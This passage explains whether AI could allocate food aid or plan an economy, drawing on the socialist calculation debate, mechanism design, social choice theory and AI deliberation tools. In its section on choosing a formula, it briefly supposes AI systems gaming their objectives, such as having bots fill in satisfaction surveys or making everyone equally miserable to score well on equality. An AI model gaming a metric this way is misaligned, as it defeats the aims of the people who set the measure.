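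These figures depend heavily on the model. The 95 per cent range for the value of the old queue runs from 188 to 251 tons, and Altmann estimated a gain of 17.1 per cent in an earlier version of the paper. In both of his estimates and in Prendergast's, the new system was substantially better.

Altmann also simulated intermediate systems to find out where the gain came from. About 16 per cent came from offering each load to every food bank, since under the old queue there was time to offer it to only about ten. Another 36 per cent came from letting food banks show how much they wanted a load. The remaining 48 per cent came from auctioning many loads at once, so that food banks could see what else was available before they chose. A central computer could easily list the loads together without any special currency, but the food banks would still have to choose among them. When Altmann simulated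 random deliveries that food banks could almost never refuse, the result was worse than giving them no food, because storing unwanted food is costly.

### Why Feeding America could not simply ask

A food bank's needs are partly private information, meaning facts that one person or organisation holds and may have reason to misreport. If Feeding America had asked every food bank each morning what it needed, and sent the food to whichever reported the greatest need, each food bank would have gained by exaggerating.

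In the earlier example, an agency has 100 tonnes of grain for two towns that need 80 tonnes each. If it divides the grain in proportion to the needs they report, each town can get more by claiming more, whatever the other reports. When both tell the truth, each receives 50 tonnes. If one reports 160 instead, it receives 160/240 of the grain, or about 67 tonnes, and the honest town receives about 33. The honest town can get back to 50 only by reporting 160 too.

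Suppose a flood raises the first town's need to 120 tonnes, while the second town's need falls to 40. If 160 tonnes is the most that either town can plausibly claim, both still report 160. The agency receives the same reports with or without the flood, so no AI, however intelligent, could tell from the reports alone that needs had changed. It could halve every report on the assumption that towns claim twice what they need, but towns that expected this would have even more reason to exaggerate.

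The Choice System discourages food banks from exaggerating their needs by making them bid for food with a limited number of shares. Suppose a food bank has 1,000 shares and little use for potatoes, but a load of cereal would be worth 700 shares to it. If it only had to report its needs, it would lose nothing by claiming to need both. Under the Choice System, if it spends 400 shares on potatoes, it has only 600 left and loses the cereal to a rival that bids 650.

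Even then, a food bank that values a load at 700 shares may bid only 600, because it pays whatever it bids. Prendergast argued for a rule under which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction, the food bank could then do no better than bid its true value. Bidding 600 could lose it a load it would gladly have taken for 650, and bidding 800 could win it the load for 750, more than the load is worth to it. The committee preferred the simpler rule, under which the winner pays its own bid. A superhuman AI might invent a better rule than either. This would be a real use for its intelligence, because a good rule can get food banks to reveal facts that no amount of reasoning about free reports would uncover.

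The shares a food bank bids show how much it wants cereal compared with potatoes, but not whether its clients are hungrier than another food bank's. Feeding America judges that need when it sets the budgets, using figures on poverty, and people can still dispute who deserves priority. Prendergast adds that the system works because large amounts of food arrive every day and food banks stay in the market for years. A food bank that loses an auction today can spend its shares next week, but a starving family cannot wait that long.

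### Inferring needs without asking

Altmann's study suggests that an AI could learn a lot about needs without asking anyone. Altmann had only bids and some public data, but an AI might also have delivery records, warehouse cameras and fridge sensors. With these, it would have known about the potatoes in Idaho. It would need access to the right records to do this, but not superhuman intelligence.

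Aid agencies already collect some of this information. The World Food Programme's *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance* reports that staff in 11,000 schools use a system called School Connect to record food deliveries, stocks and meals. Another WFP system lets aid organisations see what help each person has already received. WFP says it has saved $288 million since 2022, mainly in Ukraine, by preventing unintended payments, such as those made when two agencies unknowingly help the same person.

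These records are accurate only if the people who keep them are honest. If a school receives food according to its attendance, its staff have a reason to count absent children as present. Sensor readings are harder to falsify, but if food banks with empty shelves received more food, some of them might store it elsewhere or give it away too quickly. Altmann could learn from bids because food banks had to spend shares on them. If an AI replaced the auctions and allocated food according to its own estimates, it would have no new bids to learn from, and food banks would start to think about how their behaviour affected those estimates.

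Inspecting only some reports can be enough to deter false ones. Suppose a food bank gains 10 tonnes from a false report that goes undetected and loses 50 tonnes if an inspector catches it. If inspectors check one report in five, the food bank gains 10 tonnes four times out of five and loses 50 tonnes once, an average loss of 2 tonnes per false report. An AI that was good at spotting suspicious reports could achieve the same effect with fewer inspections. But the penalty is hard to defend, because it takes food from the food bank's clients, who didn't lie.

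Some important information is never recorded. A director may know that a farmer has promised her onions on Thursday, or that half her volunteers will be away next week. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of local, temporary knowledge. It also goes out of date quickly. Altmann estimates that for around half of the food banks, the amount of food coming in and going out locally typically varies by more than a truckload from day to day. An AI could talk to every director each morning, but if a director's answers affected how much food she received, she would again have a reason to exaggerate.

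The AI could instead work for the food bank. It would know about the onions, since the food bank would have no reason to hide them from it, and it could bid within the food bank's budget of shares. Directors might be reluctant to let it. Feeding America offered to have one of its employees bid for any food bank that wanted this, but by 2017 directors had accepted only for short periods while they were on holiday. They might be more willing to trust an AI that answered to them than an employee of the organisation handing out the food, but nobody has tested this.

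### Famine without a shortage of food

People can starve in a place that has enough food for everyone. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) by examining several twentieth-century famines. His main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

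Sen argued that many people went hungry because they had lost the means to obtain food. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, but farm labourers' wages had risen much less. Suppose a labourer earns 12 coins a day and his family needs 4 kilograms of rice. When rice costs 2 coins a kilogram, he can buy 6 kilograms. When the price rises to 6 coins, he can buy only 2, and his family goes hungry even if the market has as much rice as before. People whose incomes have kept up with prices buy the rest.

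Some historians think Sen relied on unreliable harvest figures and underestimated the shortage in Bengal. His point about wages and prices can still hold if there was a shortage, because even a small one can kill people who can no longer afford food.

An AI that tracked only harvests and stocks could miss a famine of this kind. One that also tracked wages, prices and employment might warn of it months earlier, and could help an agency decide how to respond. Cash lets the labourer buy rice if traders have some to sell. But if rice is scarce, giving cash to some families can raise the price further beyond what others can afford, so the agency may have to bring in food.

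## Whether AI could plan a whole economy

Feeding America got more benefit from its food by replacing a central queue with an internal market. In the twentieth century, socialist governments did the opposite across whole economies, having officials decide what factories made and where the products went. The Soviet Union's planners became notorious for shortages and poor-quality goods.

Some people think that planners failed because they lacked data and computing power, and that AI could supply both. In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes his reasoning that big data and AI may let planners find the "invisible hand" of the market. Economists have debated whether this is possible since long before computers existed.

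### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the economist Ludwig von Mises considered an economy in which the state owns every mine, factory and machine. People could still buy and sell bread and coats, but nobody would buy or sell steel or blast furnaces, so these would have no prices. Mises argued that planners therefore could not tell which method of producing something was cheapest.

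One of his examples was building a railway. In a version with invented numbers, a tunnel through a mountain takes 100 tonnes of steel and 400 days of labour, while a track around it takes 300 tonnes and 200 days. If a tonne of steel is worth two days of labour, the tunnel takes the equivalent of 600 days and the track 800. If a tonne is worth only half a day, the tunnel takes 450 and the track 350. In a market, the builder can look up the price of steel, which reflects what other people would pay to use it, but Mises's planners have no such price.

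Mises accepted that a farmer working alone could weigh his options without prices. But he thought no single person could do this for an economy with countless products and ways of making them. That part of his argument is about the limits of human minds, so it might not apply to a superhuman AI.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that socialist planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for steel, raise it if factories asked for more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel was left over. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that computers had made his task much simpler. Economists could describe supply and demand as equations, and a computer could solve them in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age", though he accepted that some economic processes might be too complex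 for any computer.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) had already given a different reason to doubt that planners could succeed. If someone knew every resource, every method of production and everyone's preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge exists only as fragments in the minds of millions of people, and much of it would be out of date by the time a planner could collect it.

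People who argue against planning often combine three separate claims:

- **The calculation is too large.** Even a planner with all the data could not work out the best plan in time.
- **The knowledge is dispersed or tacit.** Dispersed knowledge concerns local and passing circumstances, such as a lorry that will return half empty this afternoon. It is spread over many people, and none of them has all of it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words.
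- **Some of the knowledge does not exist yet.** Nobody knows whether people will want a new product, or how cheaply a firm could make it, until somebody tries.

A faster computer would help with the calculation but would not supply missing knowledge. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reports that economists after the Second World War mostly treated the debate over socialist planning as one about calculation and thought Lange had won. Later defenders of Mises replied that planners could not write down the equations, so the number of equations was never the difficulty.

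### How the work grows

Linear programming, the method Dantzig used to find the cheapest diet, can also plan production if someone has decided how much each product is worth. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long this would take for a whole economy. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps could grow in proportion to the number of variables raised to the power of 3.5.

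The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed that it would take one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so a plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With 1,000 places, the plan has 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years.

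The planning problem is tractable, because the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. But a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about seven times as many variables in the same time. Accepting a less accurate plan would reduce the work only slightly.

Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a much more encouraging answer. They wanted to work out how much of each product an economy must make to deliver a given list of final goods. This is difficult because products are used to make one another. Suppose farmers should receive 100 tractors, each tractor takes 2 tonnes of steel, and producing 10 tonnes of steel wears out one tractor. The planner can start with 100 tractors. These take 200 tonnes of steel, and producing that steel wears out 20 tractors, so the economy must make 120. That raises the steel needed to 240 tonnes and the tractors to 124. A few more rounds bring the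 totals very close to the exact answer, 125 tractors and 250 tonnes of steel.

Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a calculation like this would take for 10 million products on a mid-1980s supercomputer:

| Method | Work grows with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations exactly | The cube of the number of products | 1.5 million years |
| Twenty rounds of approximation | The square of the number of products | About 3 years |
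| The same, skipping inputs that a product does not use | The number of products times the average number of inputs (100) | 17 minutes |

Cockshott had made a similar claim in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that adding up what a plan requires is the easy part of planning. In the tractor example, somebody has already decided that farmers should get 100 tractors rather than 90 tractors and some buses. In the example, there is also only one way to make a tractor, so the planner never faces a choice like the one between the tunnel and the track. A planner searching for a good plan would have to repeat the calculation many times.

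Cottrell and Cockshott's method for deciding which consumer goods to make relies on shoppers as well as computers. Planners would count the hours of labour needed to make each product, including the labour that went into its materials. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and spend them in shops, where planners would adjust prices until supply matched demand. If a coat that took 10 hours to make sold for 12 hours' worth of certificates, the planners would order more coats. This is a version of Lange's trial and error, and it keeps a market for consumer goods.

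A superhuman AI could probably make the calculation much faster. Shalizi's estimate of 1,000 years assumes the methods of 2012, and he says the difficulty is one of scale rather than principle. If an AI found a method whose computing time grew only in proportion to the number of variables, his 12-billion-variable plan would take about 17 minutes. He knew of no such method and saw no good reason to think one exists, but nobody has shown that one can't exist.

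### Markets have to calculate too

According to Shalizi, planners wouldn't save any work by setting only the prices and letting firms decide what to make, because with the methods he knew of, finding the right prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

Economists often describe a market as settling into an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every product. Computer scientists have shown that, for some kinds of preferences, finding such prices is as hard as solving a family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. A market consists of people and firms, with their own computers, taking one step after another. If no computer could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is no reason to expect a market to reach it either.

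Real markets solve an easier problem than a planner would have to. Shalizi describes a result by Rob Axtell that when people trade in pairs, the number of steps they need to reach an equilibrium grows roughly as the square of the number of variables. A market 1,000 times as large therefore takes about a million times as long, rather than 30 billion times. But the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom first, and may be quite different from the one a planner would calculate.

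Fixed costs are a problem for both planners and markets. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a lot of fuel even if the plane is nearly empty, so a planner can't run a tenth of a flight to serve a tenth of the passengers. No general method handles choices like this quickly. Fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets use resources efficiently, because they help large firms become monopolies.

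The size of the calculation is therefore a poor reason to prefer markets to an AI planner. Neither can be relied on to find the best possible outcome, and the planner would only have to do better than a market. Its ability to do so would depend on the information it has.

### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI makes dispersed knowledge easy to move. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be the head office of a café chain and the people running two of its cafés:

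1. The three agree on who will own the cafés. Headquarters owns both under centralisation, and each manager owns her own under decentralisation.
2. Each of them puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat.
3. The cafés earn money, and the three divide it. A manager who could earn more without the others can demand a larger share.

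They divide the money by a rule called the Shapley value. Each of the three receives the average of what they add to the business when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. A manager's reward for extra effort is therefore one-third of what the effort adds when all three work together, plus one-sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus half of what it adds when she works alone.

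Suppose a bit of extra effort adds 1 when she and headquarters have only her café. If they have both cafés, the same effort adds λ (lambda), because headquarters can coordinate the two. If she has her café but no headquarters, it adds α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1 that measures her local autonomy.

The reward from all three working together is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest of her reward depends on ownership:

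- Under centralisation it is λ/6. She gets nothing from the option of working alone, because she would have no café.
- Under decentralisation it is 1/6 + α/2.

Centralisation rewards her effort more if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, that is, if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It also rewards headquarters' effort at least as much as decentralisation does, so above this threshold centralisation is more efficient. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, and with λ at 1.8 the reward for her effort is 0.30 under centralisation and about 0.27 under decentralisation. Centralisation can still be more efficient below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

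### When knowledge can't move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by supposing that each café is useless without knowledge that only its own manager has and cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is working with it, the other café adds nothing, because neither she nor headquarters knows how to run it. Her reward under central ownership therefore loses the coordination gain and falls from λ/6 to 1/6. Decentralisation still gives her 1/6 + α/2, and headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so decentralisation is now more efficient however large λ is.

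If AI can record the manager's knowledge and send it to headquarters, centralisation is again more efficient when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is already making much more knowledge transferable. It can read old paper records, learn skills from examples of experts at work, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see such habits in its till records.

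Headquarters must also be able to use everything it receives. In a version of the model with *N* similar managers, headquarters can coordinate only *K* of the cafés, and centralisation is more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can coordinate 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can coordinate all 100. An AI that can take in more information at once therefore makes centralisation more attractive, even if the cafés do not change.

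Some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to schedule dough mixing, baking and free samples in its shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. This fits their prediction that information technology leads to larger firms, though other things also helped large chains grow.

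They discuss several conditions that could still favour decentralisation:

- Some knowledge may resist recording, such as how to read a customer's face or handle a case so rare that there are few examples to learn from.
- Distance causes delays. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.
- Nobody can foresee every situation, so even an economy run by AIs might need local ones with the authority to act when something unexpected happens.
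- Laws on competition, privacy and professional licences can prevent centralisation, and people may simply want a human judge or doctor.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical conditions to matter less as AI improves. They add that local decisions may be better during turbulence and innovation, and warn that concentrated economic power can become political power.

### From a company to an economy

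The model gives good reason to expect larger companies, but much weaker reason to expect a planned economy. In the model, everyone knows what the cafés' output is worth. This is roughly true for a real chain because customers pay for their coffee and could go to a rival instead. The chain also buys beans, ovens and labour at market prices.

Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that central planning within a firm works only because markets outside it supply prices. A head office deciding between two ovens can compare their prices. If it ran every business in the country, it would have no market prices to compare, which is Mises's problem with the railway. It could calculate its own values for steel and labour from the plan, as Lange proposed, but only if it had accurate data about how every business could use them.

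Even if AI makes knowledge easier to transfer, managers may still have reasons to hide what they know. A factory manager whose target depends on the capacity he reports will want to underreport it, just as food banks would have gained by exaggerating their needs. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to the planner.

### Tacit knowledge and self-driving cars

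In *AI won't fix central planning*, the think tank Cosmos Institute replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that some knowledge cannot be transferred at all. It draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to state the physics, and learning the physics would not teach someone to ride.

Polanyi thought driving was similar, and said that no amount of theory about the motor car could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars now have much of that skill. Their developers trained machine-learning systems on recordings and practice instead of having drivers put the skill into words. A machine can therefore learn a skill that is tacit for people.

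The Cosmos Institute accepts this about driving but thinks business is different. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She interprets his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his past behaviour using her years of experience in the same town. In the institute's view, greater processing power cannot give an AI this ability, because an AI has only the data somebody chose to record, and that choice already required human judgement.

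An AI might still learn to make good loans. A camera, like the bank manager's senses, picks up only some of what is there, but it records a man's posture whether or not anyone thought posture was important. The bank also eventually finds out which borrowers repaid. If certain pauses tend to come before a default, a system with enough recordings could learn this without being told to look for them.

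Lending is still harder to learn than driving, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Borrowers may also change how they behave once they know what the AI bases its decisions on, whereas a road does not change in response to the car. These difficulties would make an AI's judgement worse, but they affect human bank managers as well.

Dispersed knowledge has to be gathered continually, whereas an AI needs to learn a tacit skill such as driving only once, and then every copy can do it. Knowing that a particular lorry is half empty this afternoon is useful only today, and tomorrow there will be new facts like it to collect. A planner would need constant, honest reports from everywhere, and as with the food banks, getting them would depend more on access and incentives than on intelligence.

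### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation cannot replace competition as a process of discovery. They think Lange and his modern successors assume away the problem by imagining an economy where all the facts are known and nothing changes. They describe the market as a "social learning process" (quoted in Conversable Economist). A firm learns what a new factory costs to run by running it, and customers learn what they would choose when they see the options.

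The Cosmos Institute's main example is the Walkman, a portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. Others at Sony objected, and the company's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Morita went ahead anyway, and the Walkman was a success. The institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted could have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

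The Sony example is good evidence against planning from surveys but weaker evidence against an AI planner, because Morita got the idea from watching how people behaved, not from competition, and an AI could do that too. But he could not know in advance whether the product would sell, and Sony found out by selling it.

Lange used a similar example to argue for planning. He pointed out that the television industry created the demand for televisions, so today's prices are a poor guide to which new industries to build. He concluded that planners should use judgement and calculation to make long-term investments rather than leaving them to the market. But a planner who doesn't know what people will want has to guess, just as an entrepreneur does, and the harder problem is finding out quickly which guesses are wrong.

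The economist Israel Kirzner tells a story about a different kind of discovery. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then realises that it is only marbles in a plastic container and that she could have made it at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought of combining them. The Cosmos Institute uses this story to show that entrepreneurs need alertness as well as information. But a superhuman AI should be very good at noticing useful combinations of known facts. The AI that found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture did this with tools from another branch of mathematics.

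### Could an AI planner run its own trials?

An AI planner could have learned much of what Sony learned by making 5,000 small cassette players, putting them in the shops of one city and seeing whether people bought them. Davidson objects that such knowledge arises only from people acting in a market, so no system outside the market can have it. If knowledge is defined that way, the planner cannot have it, but it could still use the sales figures to decide whether to make more players.

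The planner could learn as much from its trials as a market does only if people were free to refuse the product and spend their money on something else. If it gave away 5,000 cassette players, it would learn only that people will take them for free. The planner would also need to know what else it could have made with the same plastic, metal and labour, which brings back Mises's problem. It could estimate this from its plan, but the estimate would be wrong if factories had misreported what they could do.

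The planner must also try some ideas that it thinks are bad. Most of Sony would have rejected the Walkman, but it reached the shops because someone who disagreed had the power to go ahead. In a market, an inventor rejected by one company can try another or start her own. If a single AI decides which ideas to test, it may never test one that it underrates, and copies of the AI are likely to make the same mistake.

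Planners could reduce this risk by setting aside money for unlikely ideas, or by giving several different AIs their own budgets. They could then give more money to the AIs whose products sold well. But the more independently these AIs acted, and the more their budgets depended on success, the more the arrangement would resemble competing firms with a single owner.

Boettke and Candela's argument is therefore strong against a planner that collects data and calculates a plan, but weaker against one that experiments. Greater intelligence would help the second kind of planner choose better experiments and learn more from each, but customers would still need time to try the results.

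There is little direct evidence about how well an AI would plan an economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop in 2025. The shop lost money, and some of the model's decisions were comically bad. Later models may do much better, but even a very profitable shop would show only that an AI can run a business in an economy where other people set most of the prices.

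Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that followers of Mises and Hayek are wrong to treat advances in computing as irrelevant to planning. They are right as far as calculation is concerned, and AI could also reduce the difficulties with dispersed and tacit knowledge. The Cosmos Institute replies that any system can sound possible if one assumes an all-knowing machine. This is a fair objection to people who assume that an AI would have the data it needs, but not to a specific proposal for how it would get that data.

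### Assisting markets

An AI could improve how an economy uses its resources without replacing the market. A retailer's AI could predict how many coats each shop will sell, and customers would still be free not to buy them. Many electricity markets already use a central computer. Power station operators submit how much electricity they can supply and at what price, and the computer finds the cheapest combination that meets demand. Lange himself thought that socialist managers should use both computers and markets.

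Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute make a more ambitious proposal. They point out that people often pay for hours or subscriptions when they want a result, such as better health. AI intermediaries could represent large groups of consumers, assess whether a supplier had helped them, and pay accordingly. The Cosmos Institute objects that the AI would have to turn each person's rough idea of a good life into something it could measure, and that few users would inspect how it did so. The risk would be smaller if people could easily switch intermediaries or buy directly.

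Planning and markets already coexist on a large scale. Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed organisations on Earth in green and market transactions in red. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside organisations that plan much of what they do. Shalizi expects planning to become possible in larger areas as computing power grows, and superhuman AI could enlarge those areas a great deal.

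A government could let an AI plan one industry before handing over the rest. This would be safer than abolishing all markets at once, and it would test the AI's forecasts and its ability to get honest reports. But it would not test whether the AI could manage without market prices, because an AI running the steel industry could still look up the market prices of coal, electricity and labour.

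## Economic policy and disagreement about aims

Somebody has to tell a planner what to plan for. In the tractor example, the calculation began only after someone had decided that farmers should get 100 tractors. An AI that planned an economy or advised a central bank would depend on similar decisions.

Suppose every member of a central bank's committee accepts an AI's forecast that a rate rise will lower inflation by half a percentage point and eliminate 200,000 jobs. Anna would accept losing up to 500,000 jobs to cut inflation by one point, and so up to 250,000 for half a point. She votes for the rise. Ben would accept losing only 300,000 jobs for one point, or 150,000 for half a point, so he votes against it. A forecast of only 100,000 lost jobs would change Ben's vote, but no forecast can show which of them weighs jobs against prices correctly.

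When people argue about which policy is best, they usually dispute both the facts and the aims, and they may not know which one divides them.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, thought planners had gone wrong by treating social problems like problems in science. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call a problem "tame" if the task is clear and people can tell when someone has done it, as with solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. They call other problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than immoral, and think nearly all questions of public policy are wicked, even where to put a motorway. They list ten properties of wicked problems:

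1. Nobody can fully state the problem before choosing a remedy. Someone who blames poverty on bad schools is already proposing better schools.
2. The work has no natural end. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
3. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false.
4. Nobody can fully test a solution, because its consequences keep spreading.
5. Every attempt counts. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it.
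6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Each problem is unique in ways that may matter. An underground railway that suits San Francisco may not suit a city with different commuters.
8. Each problem may be a symptom of another, as street crime may be of poverty.
9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. Planners have no right to be wrong. Scientists may propose ideas that fail, but planners are answerable to the people whose lives they change.

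A superhuman AI could reduce some of these difficulties by suggesting remedies nobody had thought of, tracing the effects of a motorway further, and ruling out some explanations of crime. It would help least with deciding what counts as better. Before a computer can search for the best plan, somebody has to decide which plans are allowed and how to score them, which Rittel and Webber call "the wicked part of the problem".

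"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) may exaggerate how many policy problems are "wicked", meaning too ill-defined to have a definitive solution. The paper itself says that earlier professionals were very successful at paving streets, piping clean water and building sewers, because most people agreed they were needed. An AI could do a great deal of good on public problems where people still agree.

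### Choosing a formula

Socher argues that people must define "solved" before AI can solve anything for them, and he had to do this in his own research. He and his colleagues built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which some AI agents worked while another learned to set taxes. They trained the tax-setting agent to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

Other formulas would also reward both. With invented numbers, two of them lead to opposite policies:

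| | Equality | Productivity | Equality × productivity | Equality × productivity² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| High taxes | 0.6 | 90 | 54 | 4,860 |

High taxes score best under the first formula and low taxes under the second. A more intelligent tax-setter would find better taxes for whichever formula it was given, but the simulation contains no evidence about which formula people should choose.

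Socher also worries about what a formula leaves out. The AI Economist could have scored well by making everyone equally miserable. An AI told to maximise a company's customer satisfaction scores might have a million bots fill in the survey. A more intelligent system could avoid such mistakes, as it could have avoided Dantzig's vinegar diet. But Anna and Ben want different things, and an AI that understood both of them perfectly would still have to favour one or find something else they could both accept.

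### A vote that goes in circles

People often settle disagreements about aims by voting. Suppose a country can afford one of three policies, and its voters belong to three groups of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Tax cut | Food subsidy | Debt reduction |
| Labourers | Food subsidy | Debt reduction | Tax cut |
| Pensioners | Debt reduction | Tax cut | Food subsidy |

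Shopkeepers and pensioners prefer the tax cut to the food subsidy, so the tax cut wins by two to one. The food subsidy beats debt reduction by two to one, because shopkeepers and labourers prefer it. But debt reduction also beats the tax cut by two to one, because labourers and pensioners prefer it. Whichever policy the country adopts, there is another that two-thirds of voters prefer.

Parliament could vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third. If it starts with the tax cut and the food subsidy, debt reduction wins in the end. If it starts with the food subsidy and debt reduction, the tax cut wins. An AI that chose the order of the votes would in effect choose the policy.

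Each policy is in exactly the same position in the rankings as the other two, so any method that treats all groups and all policies alike must declare a tie, however intelligent the person or AI applying it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the whole group. He set these conditions:

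- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is consistent. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, not on where they put C.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are at least two voters. Majority voting between pairs of options breaks the consistency condition, as the three groups show. A points system is consistent, but it lets a third option affect the order of the other two. Suppose three voters rank the tax cut first, the food subsidy second and debt reduction last, while two rank the food subsidy first, debt reduction second and the tax cut last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the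 food subsidy beats the tax cut by 7 points to 6. Without debt reduction on the ballot, the tax cut beats the food subsidy by three votes to two, although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

An AI that worked out a group's ranking from its members' rankings would be applying a rule, however complicated, so it would have to break one of the conditions too. If it ignored their rankings and imposed its own, it could put B above A even when everyone preferred A.

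The theorem doesn't show that all voting rules are equally bad, or that every vote ends in a cycle. If the only question is whether a tax should be 20, 30 or 40 per cent, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, one rate will beat or tie with each of the others.

It also applies only to rules that use rankings. An AI might instead estimate how strongly each person feels and choose the policy with the highest total. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. They also point out that people could gain by exaggerating. A superhuman AI might be hard to fool, but someone would still have to decide how to use its estimates. Suppose one policy gives three people satisfaction of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. The first has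 the higher total, 19 against 17, but the second is much better for the worst-off person.

### Whether aims have right answers

Moral realists would say that Anna and Ben's disagreement might have a correct answer, because they hold that some claims about what people should aim for are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Derek Parfit, a moral realist, argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If he was right, a superhuman AI might find arguments that settle disputes people have had for centuries.

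This is possible, and Rittel and Webber deny it without refuting it. But even if there are moral truths, they may not determine exactly how much inflation is acceptable in return for more jobs. The AI's answer would also be hard to confirm. Mathematicians could check the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture because they agree on what counts as a proof, whereas people who dislike a moral conclusion can often reject one of its premises.

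Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disinterested people disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences, not because they have different basic values. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage, for example, may both want the poor to earn more but disagree about how many poor workers would lose their jobs. If he was right, an AI that answered the factual question could also resolve much of the political disagreement.

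Friedman's view is probably right about some disputes, but it can't be right about people who already accept the same forecast, like Anna and Ben. He was also writing about disinterested people, which excludes an employer who would have to pay the higher wage. Talking to an AI doesn't necessarily bring people closer either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirmed earlier evidence that deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study an issue and discuss it together, narrow the gap between the average views of Democrats and Republicans. It found no evidence that conversations with six language models did the same, though these lasted only about ten minutes.

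### The Habermas Machine

An AI could also help people with different aims find something they can all accept. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

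1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The group ranks these, and each person writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

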